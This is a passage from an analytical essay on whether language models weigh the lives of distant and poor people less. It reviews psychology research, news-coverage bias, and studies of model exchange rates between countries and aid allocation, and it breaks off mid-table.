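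These findings are compatible if distance affects people's judgments mainly through factors that usually accompany it. In the score set out earlier, sparse news about a victim leads to a poor estimate or to the victim being left out, and doubt about whether help will work lowers the estimated benefit. Of these factors, only the preference for one's own group directly lowers the moral weight given to outsiders.

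Distance may matter more when people decide whom to harm. PsyPost's *physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* describes experiments in which people decided whether to sacrifice someone to save a greater number. Participants were more willing to do so when the victim seemed farther away, even when the action was the same. The choices were hypothetical, but building a dam or a mine that benefits many people at the expense of a few involves the same kind of trade-off, and the few are often far from whoever decides.

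Age and culture also matter. Marshall and Wilks (2024), in *Does Distance Matter?*, gave 406 American adults and children aged 5 to 9 stories in which one stranger could help another. Younger children gave physical distance less weight than older children and adults did. The younger children tended to justify the duty to help by how bad the situation was (somebody might have broken a leg), while older children were more likely to say that people can choose what they do. The results for social distance depended on how the stories conveyed it.

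In an earlier experiment, which Marshall and colleagues describe in their review, researchers asked children aged 5 to 10 in five countries whether a parent, a friend or a stranger had to help a child who was hungry or had fallen. The youngest children in every country thought all three did. By about age 8 to 10, most children in Germany and the United States thought only parents did. Older children in India and Japan generally still thought all three did, and those in Uganda were even more likely than younger ones to say that friends and strangers had to help.

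Marshall and colleagues suggest that children may learn the narrower view from the people around them, although a growing awareness that helping means giving something up could also explain it. If children do learn it, a model could learn it from text too, and a model trained mainly on American and European writing would be exposed to the narrow view more often than to the Ugandan one. This is only a conjecture. The studies asked about duties one at a time, without trade-offs, and it is much less clear what children of different ages actually do for strangers.

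### One child or three million

People often learn about distant others through statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested how this affects giving. They paid people $5 for an unrelated survey and then handed them an appeal from the charity Save the Children. One version described Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali. Another gave statistics on hunger in several African countries, such as the number of children short of food in Malawi. In one experiment, people gave $2.38 on average after reading about Rokia and $1.14 after reading the statistics. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced giving.

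All the victims were in Africa, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of distance. It does suggest that people who are far away are at a further disadvantage when they appear only as totals. The women in the Burkina Faso clinic registers are in that position, and so are many of the very poor in the text that models learn from.

The effect may be weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Revisiting and rethinking the identifiable victim effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated two of the experiments with hypothetical donations and found no difference between the appeals. They also found signs that journals had tended to publish the positive results. The original participants gave real money, which could explain the discrepancy, but textbook descriptions of the effect are not enough reason to assume that a model has picked up a strong bias of this sort.

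### From bias to text

News coverage shows more clearly what gets written about. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examines which of about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002 were reported by the American television networks. From this it estimates how many people a disaster must kill in each part of the world to have the same chance of coverage.

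| Where the disaster happens | Deaths needed for an equal chance of coverage |
|---|---|
| Europe | 1 |
| South and Central America | 3 |
| Asia | 43 |
| Africa | 45 |
| Pacific | 91 |

An earthquake that killed 450 people in Africa would have about the same chance of making the American news as one that killed 10 in Europe. Trade, migration, shared culture and the locations of foreign correspondents may all contribute to the pattern. Distance doesn't explain it, because most of Europe is farther from the United States than Central America is.

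The type of disaster mattered even more. A food shortage had to kill almost 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. A volcano erupts on a particular day and makes good pictures, whereas a famine builds up over months. But food shortages kill mainly the very poor, so the very poor would lose coverage even if editors didn't care where victims lived.

Coverage also affected which disasters received American relief. Eisensee and Strömberg compared disasters on quiet news days with those on busy ones, such as during the Olympic Games, which don't affect how much help victims need. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

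A model trained on such coverage would learn more about European disasters than African ones, and when asked to list the worst disasters of a decade, it may leave out African ones that killed more people. It is unclear whether it would also learn that an African death matters less, because the bias lies in how many reports exist, and a report on a famine rarely says that the victims count for little and usually implies the opposite. The web also contains much besides American television, including the disaster statistics that Eisensee and Strömberg used to show what the networks had missed.

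### Models that finish a sentence

The clearest evidence that models copy this favouritism comes from *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had each of 77 models write 2,000 sentences that began "We are" or "They are", and a separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Most of the models were base models, which have only been pretrained, or early instruction-tuned ones, and all are now old.

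Of the 56 models that could simply continue "We are" or "They are", 52 wrote more positively about "we" and 50 wrote more negatively about "they". Across these models, the odds that a sentence was positive were 93 per cent higher for "we", and the odds that it was negative were 115 per cent higher for "they". For instance, if 40 per cent of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 56 per cent of the "We are" sentences would be.

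Hu and colleagues then ran the same analysis on human-written sentences from four collections of web text of the kind used in pretraining. The two figures were 68 and 70 per cent. Most of the 56 models, compared individually, did not differ significantly from the human average.

To test whether this resemblance was a coincidence, the researchers further trained several families of models on posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The "we" figure for those models rose from 86 to 361 per cent, and the "they" figure from 83 to 550. When they repeated the training with one small model, but first deleted every positive "we" post and every negative "they" post, its bias stayed near or below its original level. This is good evidence that models pick up this bias from text, and that developers can reduce it by choosing the text.

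Feedback training seems to reduce it too. Models trained on people's preferences showed less of both biases than their base models. Models trained only to follow instructions showed less hostility to "they" but no less warmth to "we". The comparison is imperfect because chat models tend to answer a bare "We are" repetitively, so Hu and colleagues had to add surrounding text to the prompt. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, the added text lowered the bias in some and raised it in one. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) found similar asymmetries in Chinese. Instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in sentiment there too, but a gap in toxic language was more persistent.

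A model's preference for "we" over "they" may have little to do with moral weight. A company's website may describe its staff as a talented team, while a customer's complaint calls them crooks. A model trained on both will praise "we" and abuse "they" without ranking the interests of either. "They" also doesn't refer specifically to foreigners or the poor. The test does show that a pattern in human writing can pass into a model nearly unchanged, and that later training can weaken it. Researchers would need a test in which somebody's interests are at stake to learn whether the same happens to judgments about who should get help.

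### Models that judge

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models short dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. A relational version replaced the hostages with "your family", an emotional version described the suffering vividly, and a third spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do. To reduce the effects of wording and chance, they asked each question 60 times, in three formats and with the two answers in both orders.

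Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule in every version, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The relational version, which made the victims family members, had the smallest average effect on the models but the largest effect on people. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, it raised support for breaking the rule by 12.2 points, compared with 10.5 for the vivid description and 8.3 for the spelled-out benefits.

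The averages do not show that every model is less partial than people are, because individual models varied and the human figures come from 20 dilemmas while the models' come from up to 269. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was among the models that reacted most to the emotional and relational versions. Models also did not necessarily react to closeness in the same dilemmas as people did. For six models, each picked as its developer's closest match to the survey, the correlation between the model's shifts and people's ranged from 0.09 to 0.43. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

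Shifts of this size need a control, because irrelevant changes can also alter models' answers. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant anecdotes, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant anecdotes lowered one small Llama model's probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30 per cent. Pleasant anecdotes also lowered it. GPT-4.1 was steadier. In ambiguous dilemmas from the same collection that Sauter and Schirmer used, its answers after an unpleasant anecdote did not differ reliably from those with no anecdote. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test irrelevant changes, so some of the shift they found, at least in the smaller models, may have little to do with family.

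They also showed that the sensitivity to closeness can be adjusted. In one small Llama model, they recorded how internal activity differed between the original and altered dilemmas, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered. Subtracting enough of it cancelled the effect of closeness but lowered scores on tests of general ability by one to three points. Developers might use this method to make an adviser more impartial, or reverse it to make a companion more loyal.

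*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) measures models' predictions about human partiality separately from their recommendations. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crime is fraud, burglary or assault, at four levels of severity. Assault, for instance, ranges from a shove in a hallway to a beating that puts the victim in hospital. For every combination, six models answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. With variations in wording, this made 1,296 prompts.

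On average, the models answered yes to the first and third questions more than 90 per cent of the time. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and that figure fell much more steeply as the wrongdoer became closer. Their explanations used more words about loyalty when they predicted what people do, and more about harm when they judged what is right.

The models had therefore learned that people protect those close to them, but mostly did not do the same in their own decisions. Human partiality in the training text need not become a model's own partiality. Some partiality did remain, since reporting also fell with closeness on the other two questions, but nearly every answer was yes, which left little room for a difference to show. The check against real people was small, with four annotators and 80 scenarios. It also compared answers to different questions, because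 the annotators judged whether a case should be reported, while the models predicted whether people would report it.

The question a model is asked may matter a great deal to the very poor. If it is asked which of two villages should get a grant, it might ignore how close each is to the donors. If it is asked which village would raise more money in an appeal, it would answer well by predicting that donors prefer the familiar one. A charity that followed this advice would pass the donors' bias on to the villages, even though the model gave everybody equal weight in its own judgment. The same could happen when a company uses a model to simulate its customers or a writer asks for a realistic character.

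*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* raises the possibility that a model that gives loyalty little weight is culturally selective, because duties that depend on relationships are prominent in parts of South and East Asia. An impartial model could therefore give distant people's welfare full weight while misjudging what they think is right.

### Agreeing with impartiality

Researchers can also ask models directly whether they believe in impartiality. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models from 2023 and 2024 the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists use on people. Five of its statements measure impartial beneficence, the view that one should promote everyone's good equally, even at a personal cost. One is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do others a great deal of good. The other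 four statements are about harming some people to help others. Models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers put the statements to each model 540 times in all and reversed the scale in half the versions.

The comparison group of 282 people averaged 3.65 on impartial beneficence, slightly below the neutral midpoint of 4. Ten of the models scored significantly higher, including Gemma 7B (6.14) and Gemini 1.0 Pro (5.82). One model's answers were too inconsistent to use. Of the remaining four, all large models, GPT-4 (3.64) and Llama 3 70B (4.01) did not differ significantly from people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.15) and Claude 3 Opus (3.13) scored lower. Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence, which is fair as a count of models. But the models that most people would have turned to for serious advice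 at the time mostly scored no higher than the comparison group.

Small models did not always agree with what they read, since Gemma 7B averaged only 2.42 on the statements about harming some to help others. A more serious problem is that only one of the five statements used to measure impartiality is directly about whether people should favour those close to them, and it covers physical and emotional closeness together. Others are about whether a person must give up a kidney or a leg to save somebody else. A model that rejects any duty to donate a kidney will score low even if it would allocate a willing donor's kidney to whoever needs it most, wherever they live. So the low scores of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are weak evidence of partiality, and Gemma's high score is weak evidence that it would divide an aid budget equally.

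### How to test for distance alone

None of these tests of models compares a near stranger with a far one. Hu and colleagues compare pronouns. The relational version of the hostage dilemma replaces strangers with family. In the reporting study, the close or distant person is the offender, not someone in need. The questionnaire combines distance with self-sacrifice.

A cleaner test could use the logic of Nagel and Waldmann. Suppose a user in Nairobi has money to help only one of two equally poor Kenyan families, one 5 kilometres away and the other 500. The prompt would describe both families at the same length and state that they need the same treatment, at the same cost, and that it is equally certain to arrive and to work. The researcher would swap which family is nearer, change the order in which the families appear, and add an unrelated detail to some prompts, as Shaw and colleagues did,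 to see how much the answers change for no good reason. The model should also be free to answer that the two have an equal claim. If it still chose the nearer family more often, distance itself would be the most likely reason.

A model has no home town, which complicates the comparison with human experiments. Nearness has to be measured from somebody else, who could be the user or the typical writer of the training text. A model that copied human partiality from the user's position would favour Kenyans for a Kenyan user and Canadians for a Canadian one. A model biased towards places near the typical writer would favour Canadians over Kenyans whoever was asking.

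To tell the two biases apart, a researcher could ask the same question with the user's location set to Nairobi, set to Toronto and left out. The second bias would be worse for people absent from the data, since it would count against them in every conversation. The first would also disadvantage the poorest countries. If a model favours whoever lives near the user, a district benefits in proportion to how many people in and around it use the model, and these countries have few users.

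Questions that force a model to choose between lives in different countries come closer to the test needed, because both people are strangers. But besides distance, a country's name suggests an income, a life expectancy and a government, and a model may react to any of these.

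## What models choose when asked to trade lives between countries

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) measured how many lives in one country GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated as equal to one life in another. The model mostly gave more weight to lives in poorer countries. On the most quoted reading of the results, it treated one Nigerian life as equal to about 20 American ones. A model that discounted people underrepresented in its training data would have shown the opposite pattern.

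The figure of 20 is an exchange rate, meaning that GPT-4o's choices imply it treats 20 lives in one group as equal to one life in another. The researchers calculated it from thousands of the model's one-letter replies, and most of the dispute about it concerns that calculation.

### From one-letter answers to an exchange rate

Each outcome in the experiment is a short sentence, such as one saying that a certain number of people from Nigeria are saved from terminal illness. The researchers showed the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. The model had to reply with a single letter, a forced choice that did not allow "equal" or "neither". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour one letter whatever it stands for. If the model picked the outcome that saved Nigerians in 16 of the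 20 replies, they recorded an 80 per cent preference for it.

The next step turns these percentages into utilities, numbers for how much the model prefers each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

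where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If both variances are 0.5, a gap of 0 between the means gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 84 per cent and a gap of 1.5 gives 93 per cent. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

The researchers checked the fit by using the utilities to predict choices left out of the fitting. In their main set of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, the utilities predicted 92 per cent of GPT-4o's preferences, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. GPT-4o's answers therefore followed a fairly consistent order.

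The researchers then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives saved, a is how strongly the model responds to that number, and b is the utility of saving one life, since ln(1) is zero. Because the curve is logarithmic, going from 1 life to 2 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200. The researchers dropped any group whose utilities did not fit such a curve closely.

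The exchange rate is the number of lives at which two curves reach the same height. Suppose, with invented figures, that a is 0.5 for both countries, and that b is 1 for Nigeria and −0.5 for the United States. Saving one Nigerian has a utility of 1. The matching number of Americans solves

0.5 × ln(N) − 0.5 = 1

so ln(N) = 3 and N is about 20. When both countries have the same a, the rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). It therefore depends on how much the country matters to the model compared with how much the number of lives matters.

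| Gap between countries (b₁ − b₂) | Response to numbers (a) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 403 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

With variances of 0.5, the model in each of the top three rows would choose one Nigerian over one American 93 per cent of the time. The exchange rate still ranges from under 3 to over 400, because the models differ in how much the number of lives affects their choices. A very high rate can therefore come from a model whose choices barely depend on the number of lives, even if its preference for one nationality is not extreme.

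If a differs between the two countries, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake. If a were raised to 0.6 for the United States, one Nigerian would equal 12 Americans, but ten Nigerians would equal 83, or about eight Americans per Nigerian. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into a single figure.

### Which lives GPT-4o favoured

GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives most, followed by lives in Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mazeika and colleagues highlight that it treated one Japanese life as equal to roughly ten American ones. The figure of 20 American lives for one Nigerian life comes from Arctotherium (2025), a blogger who read it off their chart and later ran the experiment on newer models.

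Together, the two figures imply that GPT-4o valued a Nigerian life only about twice as much as a Japanese one. The gap between Japan and the United States, which are both rich, was larger. If GPT-4o had mainly been favouring people in need, the larger gap should have been between Nigeria and Japan.

Concern for the badly off is also unlikely to explain a number as high as 20. Under the weights that Layard and Oparina derived from their British survey, a point of life satisfaction counts only about three times as much for someone at 1 on the scale as for someone at 10. A larger benefit to Nigerians is an unlikely explanation too, because they have a shorter life expectancy than Americans, and a model that counted years of life gained would favor Americans.

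The pattern could come from arguments for helping poor countries, or criticism of rich ones, in the training text. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, which they suspect is due to overlapping pretraining text. Feedback training that discourages slights against non-Western people could also produce the pattern, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

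The eleven-country comparison is also a limited test of how models value people who are missing from the data. All eleven countries have large populations and appear often in English text, and the list leaves out countries such as Malawi and Laos. The category "people from Nigeria" also groups bankers in Lagos with herders who have never been online.

When the researchers grouped lives by religion instead of country, GPT-4o treated about ten Christians as equal to one atheist. Tens of millions of Nigerians are Christian, so the model could favour or disfavour the same person depending on whether the prompt mentions nationality or religion.

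### Newer models and other labels

In October 2025 Arctotherium ran the experiment on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, grouping people by race, sex, immigration status and religion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian life. GPT-5 valued all the non-white groups almost equally, but valued a white life at a twentieth of a non-white one. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave similar results to GPT-5, so the pattern is not limited to American developers. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test too.

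Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception. Its choices implied roughly equal values for lives across race and sex. Arctotherium suspects that xAI did this on purpose, but has no direct evidence. Either way, the result shows that a model trained on a lot of web text need not have lopsided exchange rates.

DeepSeek V3.1 was the only model that favoured native-born Americans over immigrants, valuing them more than four times as much as skilled immigrants. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured immigrants, valuing an undocumented immigrant more than 40 times as much as a native-born American. But it ranked "illegal aliens", another term for undocumented immigrants, second from the bottom of the same list.

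This is a serious problem for reading the rates as moral weights, because the same people should get the same weight under either name. Haiku seems to have reacted to the tone of the words, since people who write "undocumented" tend to be more sympathetic to the people they describe than those who write "illegal aliens". Country names carry similar associations, which may explain some of the gap between Nigeria and the United States.

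### Allowing the answer "equal"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave models the option of saying they were indifferent. With that option, the ranking of countries did not replicate, and lives from different countries came out equal. The paper is mostly about surveys of models' cultural values, and it uses the trade-off between lives as a case study in how a test's design can determine its result.

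Mazeika and colleagues had considered indifference, but thought their method already captured it. In the later NeurIPS version of their paper, they give the example of a choice between $3,000 and a car. GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. Averaging over both orders records these answers as a 50 per cent preference for each option. Across many models, utilities fitted to the averaged data also predicted unseen choices better.

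Averaging over both orders of the options is a good answer to the objection that the preferences are only a bias towards one letter. It does not cover a model that regards two options as equal and breaks the tie by a rule. A doctor who believes all lives are equal, given a questionnaire that allows only "Nigerian" or "American", might tick "Nigerian" every time because Americans have more people looking out for them. Averaging would then record a 100 per cent preference for Nigerians, even though the doctor would have ticked "equal" if the form had included it.

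GPT-4o may be doing something similar, in which case both results are correct. It leans towards poorer or non-Western countries when forced to choose, and calls the lives equal when given that option. Which result matters more depends on whether the decision forces a choice. A consistent lean would decide who gets the money if an aid agency could fund only one of two equally good projects, but it might never come up if the agency could split its budget.

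An answer of "equal" can mislead too. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright, and a model that has learned to say that all lives are equal could choose "equal" automatically. A better test would offer unequal numbers of lives, such as one Nigerian or 15 Americans. A model that counts lives equally should save the Americans, while one that values a Nigerian life as much as 20 American lives should save the Nigerian. If a model still answered "equal", it would be declining to count lives, so its answer would not show that it counts them equally.

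Tie-breaking between equal numbers can't fully explain the original result either. If GPT-4o had always saved the larger group and considered nationality only when the numbers matched, the exchange rates would all have been close to 1. To reach a rate of 10 or 20, it must often have chosen the smaller group. It may have treated any two groups as tied regardless of size, or it may have read the question differently from the people who wrote it.

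### Spelling out who dies

A critic on an online forum suspected that models were misreading the prompt. It describes two "observations about the state of the world" but does not say that choosing one group means losing the other, so a model might interpret it as asking which piece of news would be more welcome.

How good a piece of news seems depends on what the reader expected beforehand. The critic's example was a person cured of malaria. In Nigeria, where the disease is common, this is plainly good news. In the United States, it also means that somebody caught malaria, which could be a sign of an outbreak. A reader could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing the Nigerian more.

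To test the idea, the critic reran the experiment with the researchers' own code, but added to each option that the people in the other option died. The original wording was only that a number of people from one country were saved. The table gives GPT-4o's values with a Japanese life set at 1.

| | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| One Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| One Japanese life | 1 | 1 |
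| One American life | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| American lives equal to one Nigerian life | 12 | 2 |

The order of the three countries stayed the same, but most of the gap disappeared. The gap between Christians and atheists also shrank, from about 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life with the original wording to 1.4 with the new wording. Even with the original wording, the rate was 12 Americans to one Nigerian rather than 20, which suggests that the rate is uncertain even when the question is unchanged.

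Mazeika replied in the same discussion that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world against an assumed background. A change in wording can change which states the model infers, so Mazeika expected some change in the utilities. But Mazeika did not accept that the malaria example applied to the experiment, because people die of terminal illnesses everywhere and learning that some Americans had one would not be surprising. Mazeika also thought the two options made it clear enough that only one group would be saved.

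But if that was already clear, it is hard to see why stating it reduced the gap so much. The critic raised this point, and Mazeika did not answer it. The critic may still be wrong about the cause. Mentioning deaths could have made the model's choices depend more on the numbers, which would lower the exchange rate even if its preference between countries stayed the same. In the invented example above, tripling a from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the rate from 20 to 2.7.

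In the NeurIPS version, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, listing as a limitation that their prompts do not give every model the same background to compare against. A model that believed cancer had been cured, they note, might see little value in news of a cure. They report little distortion from this in practice.

### Thinking first, or writing for somebody

Mazeika made a larger concession in the forum discussion, saying that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when the model reasons before it answers, and that the paper would soon include this result. Mazeika compared this to the difference between people's quick and considered judgments. The NeurIPS version does not report the result, and no figures have been published. The finding would matter a great deal if confirmed, because a model that helps plan aid or allocate hospital beds will usually reason at some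 length first.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task. The models, of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most capable, could reason for up to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). The 50 outcomes included preventing one death, or adding one year of life, in each of seven world regions. Others concerned money, animals, world events and AI systems.

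They calculated exchange rates differently, by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. Suppose that in a news article, preventing a death in one region has a utility of 2 and preventing one in another region has a utility of 1, so the exchange rate is 2. If the utilities in a Reddit post are 2.4 and 0.5, the rate is 4.8, a shift by a factor of 2.4.

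Across all pairs of outcomes, exchange rates differed by a median factor of 2.47 between the tasks with the highest and lowest rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest median of the five models, 3.68, so greater capability did not bring greater stability. Most of these pairs do not compare one human life with another, and the ratio becomes erratic when a utility is close to zero. Rates between lives and large sums of money avoid the near-zero problem and are somewhat steadier, typically changing by a factor of about 1.9.

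The order of the outcomes was more stable across tasks than the rates. Rankings of all 50 outcomes from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. For the 14 outcomes about human life, the correlation between even the two most different tasks was 0.96 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.42 in a Qwen model from China. It may therefore be fair to say that a particular model tends to rank one region above another, but a report of an exact number of lives should also describe the task.

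These shifts could alter decisions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI system above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing for a video blog and for none in the other three settings.

Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models to compare 15 countries on questions such as which has cooler people or a more interesting culture. These questions measure the countries' image rather than the value of their people's lives, but the results show that the task can affect how a model treats rich and poor countries. All five models were more favourable to the Global South than on average when writing a video blog, and more favourable to the Global North than on average when they had no task. In one Llama model, changing the task significantly altered 22 of 60 sets of comparisons, while rephrasing the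 question altered 3 of 30. *Utility Engineering* elicits its exchange rates without a task, which Trhlik and colleagues argue is one particular setting rather than a neutral baseline.

Mazeika and colleagues had reported that the utilities they measured were robust. For GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the utilities hardly changed when they altered the spelling, the option labels or the phrasing of the question, or put the question in the middle of a long software task. Exchange rates could still vary widely despite these findings. A high correlation over many outcomes mostly reflects large, consistent differences in preference, such as between saving a child and receiving a mug. The rate between two countries depends on a much smaller gap in utility, which the formula magnifies. When a is 0.5, reducing the gap from 1.5 to 0.35 cuts the rate from 20 to 2, but this would hardly show in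 a correlation across 500 varied outcomes.

### Asking in another language

Mazeika and colleagues also translated their questions into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, and found that GPT-4o's utilities closely matched those in English. All of these languages have plenty of text online, so the result is weak evidence about languages with much less, such as Wolof or Lao.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025) tested 19 models, all now old, in over 100 languages on trolley problems, in which someone must decide which of two groups will die. The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human judgments on whom a driverless car should spare. The match between the models' choices and people's varied considerably from one language to another.

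A model's match with human preferences can vary between languages even if its choices don't, because people's preferences differ between the places where those languages are spoken. The dilemmas vary the number of lives and the victims' age, sex, fitness, social status and species, but not their nationality. So it remains unclear whether asking in Wolof would change a model's exchange rate between Senegalese and French lives.

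### From a letter to a decision

Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Another forum commenter pointed out that such a willingness would ordinarily show in how the model acts. GPT-4o might give military advice that sacrificed nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person, count the benefits of charities in Japan ten times over, or run a company that accepted ten times as many deaths among American workers as among Japanese workers. A researcher could test each of these in a simulation by changing only the nationality. The exchange-rate experiment included no such simulations, and GPT-4o's answers in it affected nobody.

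The researchers found some evidence that a model's utilities are related to its other behaviour. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the utilities estimated from forced choices. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance when there are many paintings, but the models still named a different option in a large minority of cases. They could also easily tell from the question that the fire was imaginary. Real requests usually come with pages of detail about costs, needs and the user's aims, any of which could outweigh a slight preference for one country.

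Even a slight lean can matter if a model makes very many close decisions, and a forced choice is a good way to find one. If GPT-4o picks Nigerians over the same number of Americans in both orders and in several wordings, it tends to break ties in their favour. The claim that it would consistently sacrifice 20 people for one is much stronger. Supporting that claim would require the model to keep choosing the smaller group when it could answer "equal", when the prompt stated who would die, after it had reasoned, and in the kind of task where the decision would arise. GPT-4o's rate shrank a great deal when the prompt stated who would die, and the ranking did not reappear when the model could answer "equal".

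The evidence that models don't assign a low moral weight to people in poor countries is stronger than the evidence for any particular exchange rate between lives. Both wordings in the forum test ranked Nigeria first of the three countries, and adding a neutral option led to equal valuations rather than a preference for Americans. If a model such as GPT-4o disadvantages Nigerians in practice, it is unlikely to be because it openly rates their lives as worth less. Audits in which models allocate money or access, with no mention of trading lives, are a better way to look for other causes.

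### Changing the utilities

Mazeika and colleagues regard unequal exchange rates as a fault to correct, and they tested a correction on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They aimed to replace its preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A real assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to deliberate on a public question. For each question, the researchers used a larger Llama model to simulate six Americans, with ages, jobs, incomes and other details drawn from United States census data and a party, Democrat or Republican, assigned at random. Each simulated citizen voted for one of two outcomes. The researchers then trained the small model to choose each outcome about as often as the assembly had.

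The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions it had not seen in training. Its answers on American policy also moved away from the cluster formed by most models' answers. An illustration in the paper shows an unequal exchange rate between American and Norwegian lives becoming one to one, but the reported tests measured only agreement with the assembly and political bias, so they do not show whether exchange rates between countries changed.

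The method shows that a developer can change these preferences with fairly little training, but who is represented now depends on who is in the simulated assembly. All the simulated citizens were American, so Nigerians and Pakistanis had no say in how their lives were valued. Drawing the profiles from a world census would be fairer, but the votes would still be a model's guesses at how those people would vote.

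## What models do when they share out scarce help

Aid agencies rarely face choices as stark as those in the exchange-rate experiments, but they must decide whom to help first, with less and less money. Development aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, the largest annual fall on record, according to OECD figures quoted in *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026). Humanitarian aid fell by 35.8 per cent. The United Nations asked for $47.4 billion for its 2025 appeals and received $12 billion. For 2026 it counts 239 million people in need, but it has asked for money to help only 135 million and has a smaller plan for 87 million.

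Software already helps decide who gets scarce aid. Togo's Novissi programme used mobile-phone data to look for the poorest 29 per cent of households, and in rural areas it missed 53 per cent of those who should have qualified. A test based on household surveys would have missed about 37 per cent, but it needed a national register that Togo did not have. The government could have targeted whole areas instead, but that would have missed 55 to 67 per cent.

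Nowak proposes a model, AllotNet, that would learn from people in many cultures how they think aid should be shared out, and put households in a queue for a person to review. It fits eight sets of preferences rather than one, to avoid the averaging problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues found in ordinary reward models. So far Nowak has validated it only in 5.6 million simulated sessions, in which synthetic people followed preferences fixed in advance. AllotNet recovered those preferences well, but this does not show how it would perform with real judgments or households.

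An overstretched agency might turn to a general-purpose language model to help decide who receives aid. Researchers have begun to test how these models divide scarce resources.

### Two emails and one reply

*Need or Reputation?* had five models play a university professor who receives two equally polite emails. The senders have the same academic rank, but one is from the Global North and the other from the Global South. Both ask for the same thing (a paywalled paper, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV), and the professor can help only one. Combining 32 Northern and 80 Southern countries, three kinds of request, four academic ranks and both orders of the senders gave 307,200 prompts across the five models.

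In a pilot, all five models received one realistic email at a time and approved every request, whatever the country, so the researchers forced them to choose. An assistant that answered emails as they arrived would probably treat both senders alike. But while a paper can be sent to any number of people, grants and hospital beds are limited, and the forced choice may be a better guide to how models would allocate them.

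| Model | Chose the Southern sender (mean) | Northern sender listed first (median) | Southern sender listed first (median) | Estimate for countries of equal income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 85.0% | 92.0% | 60% |
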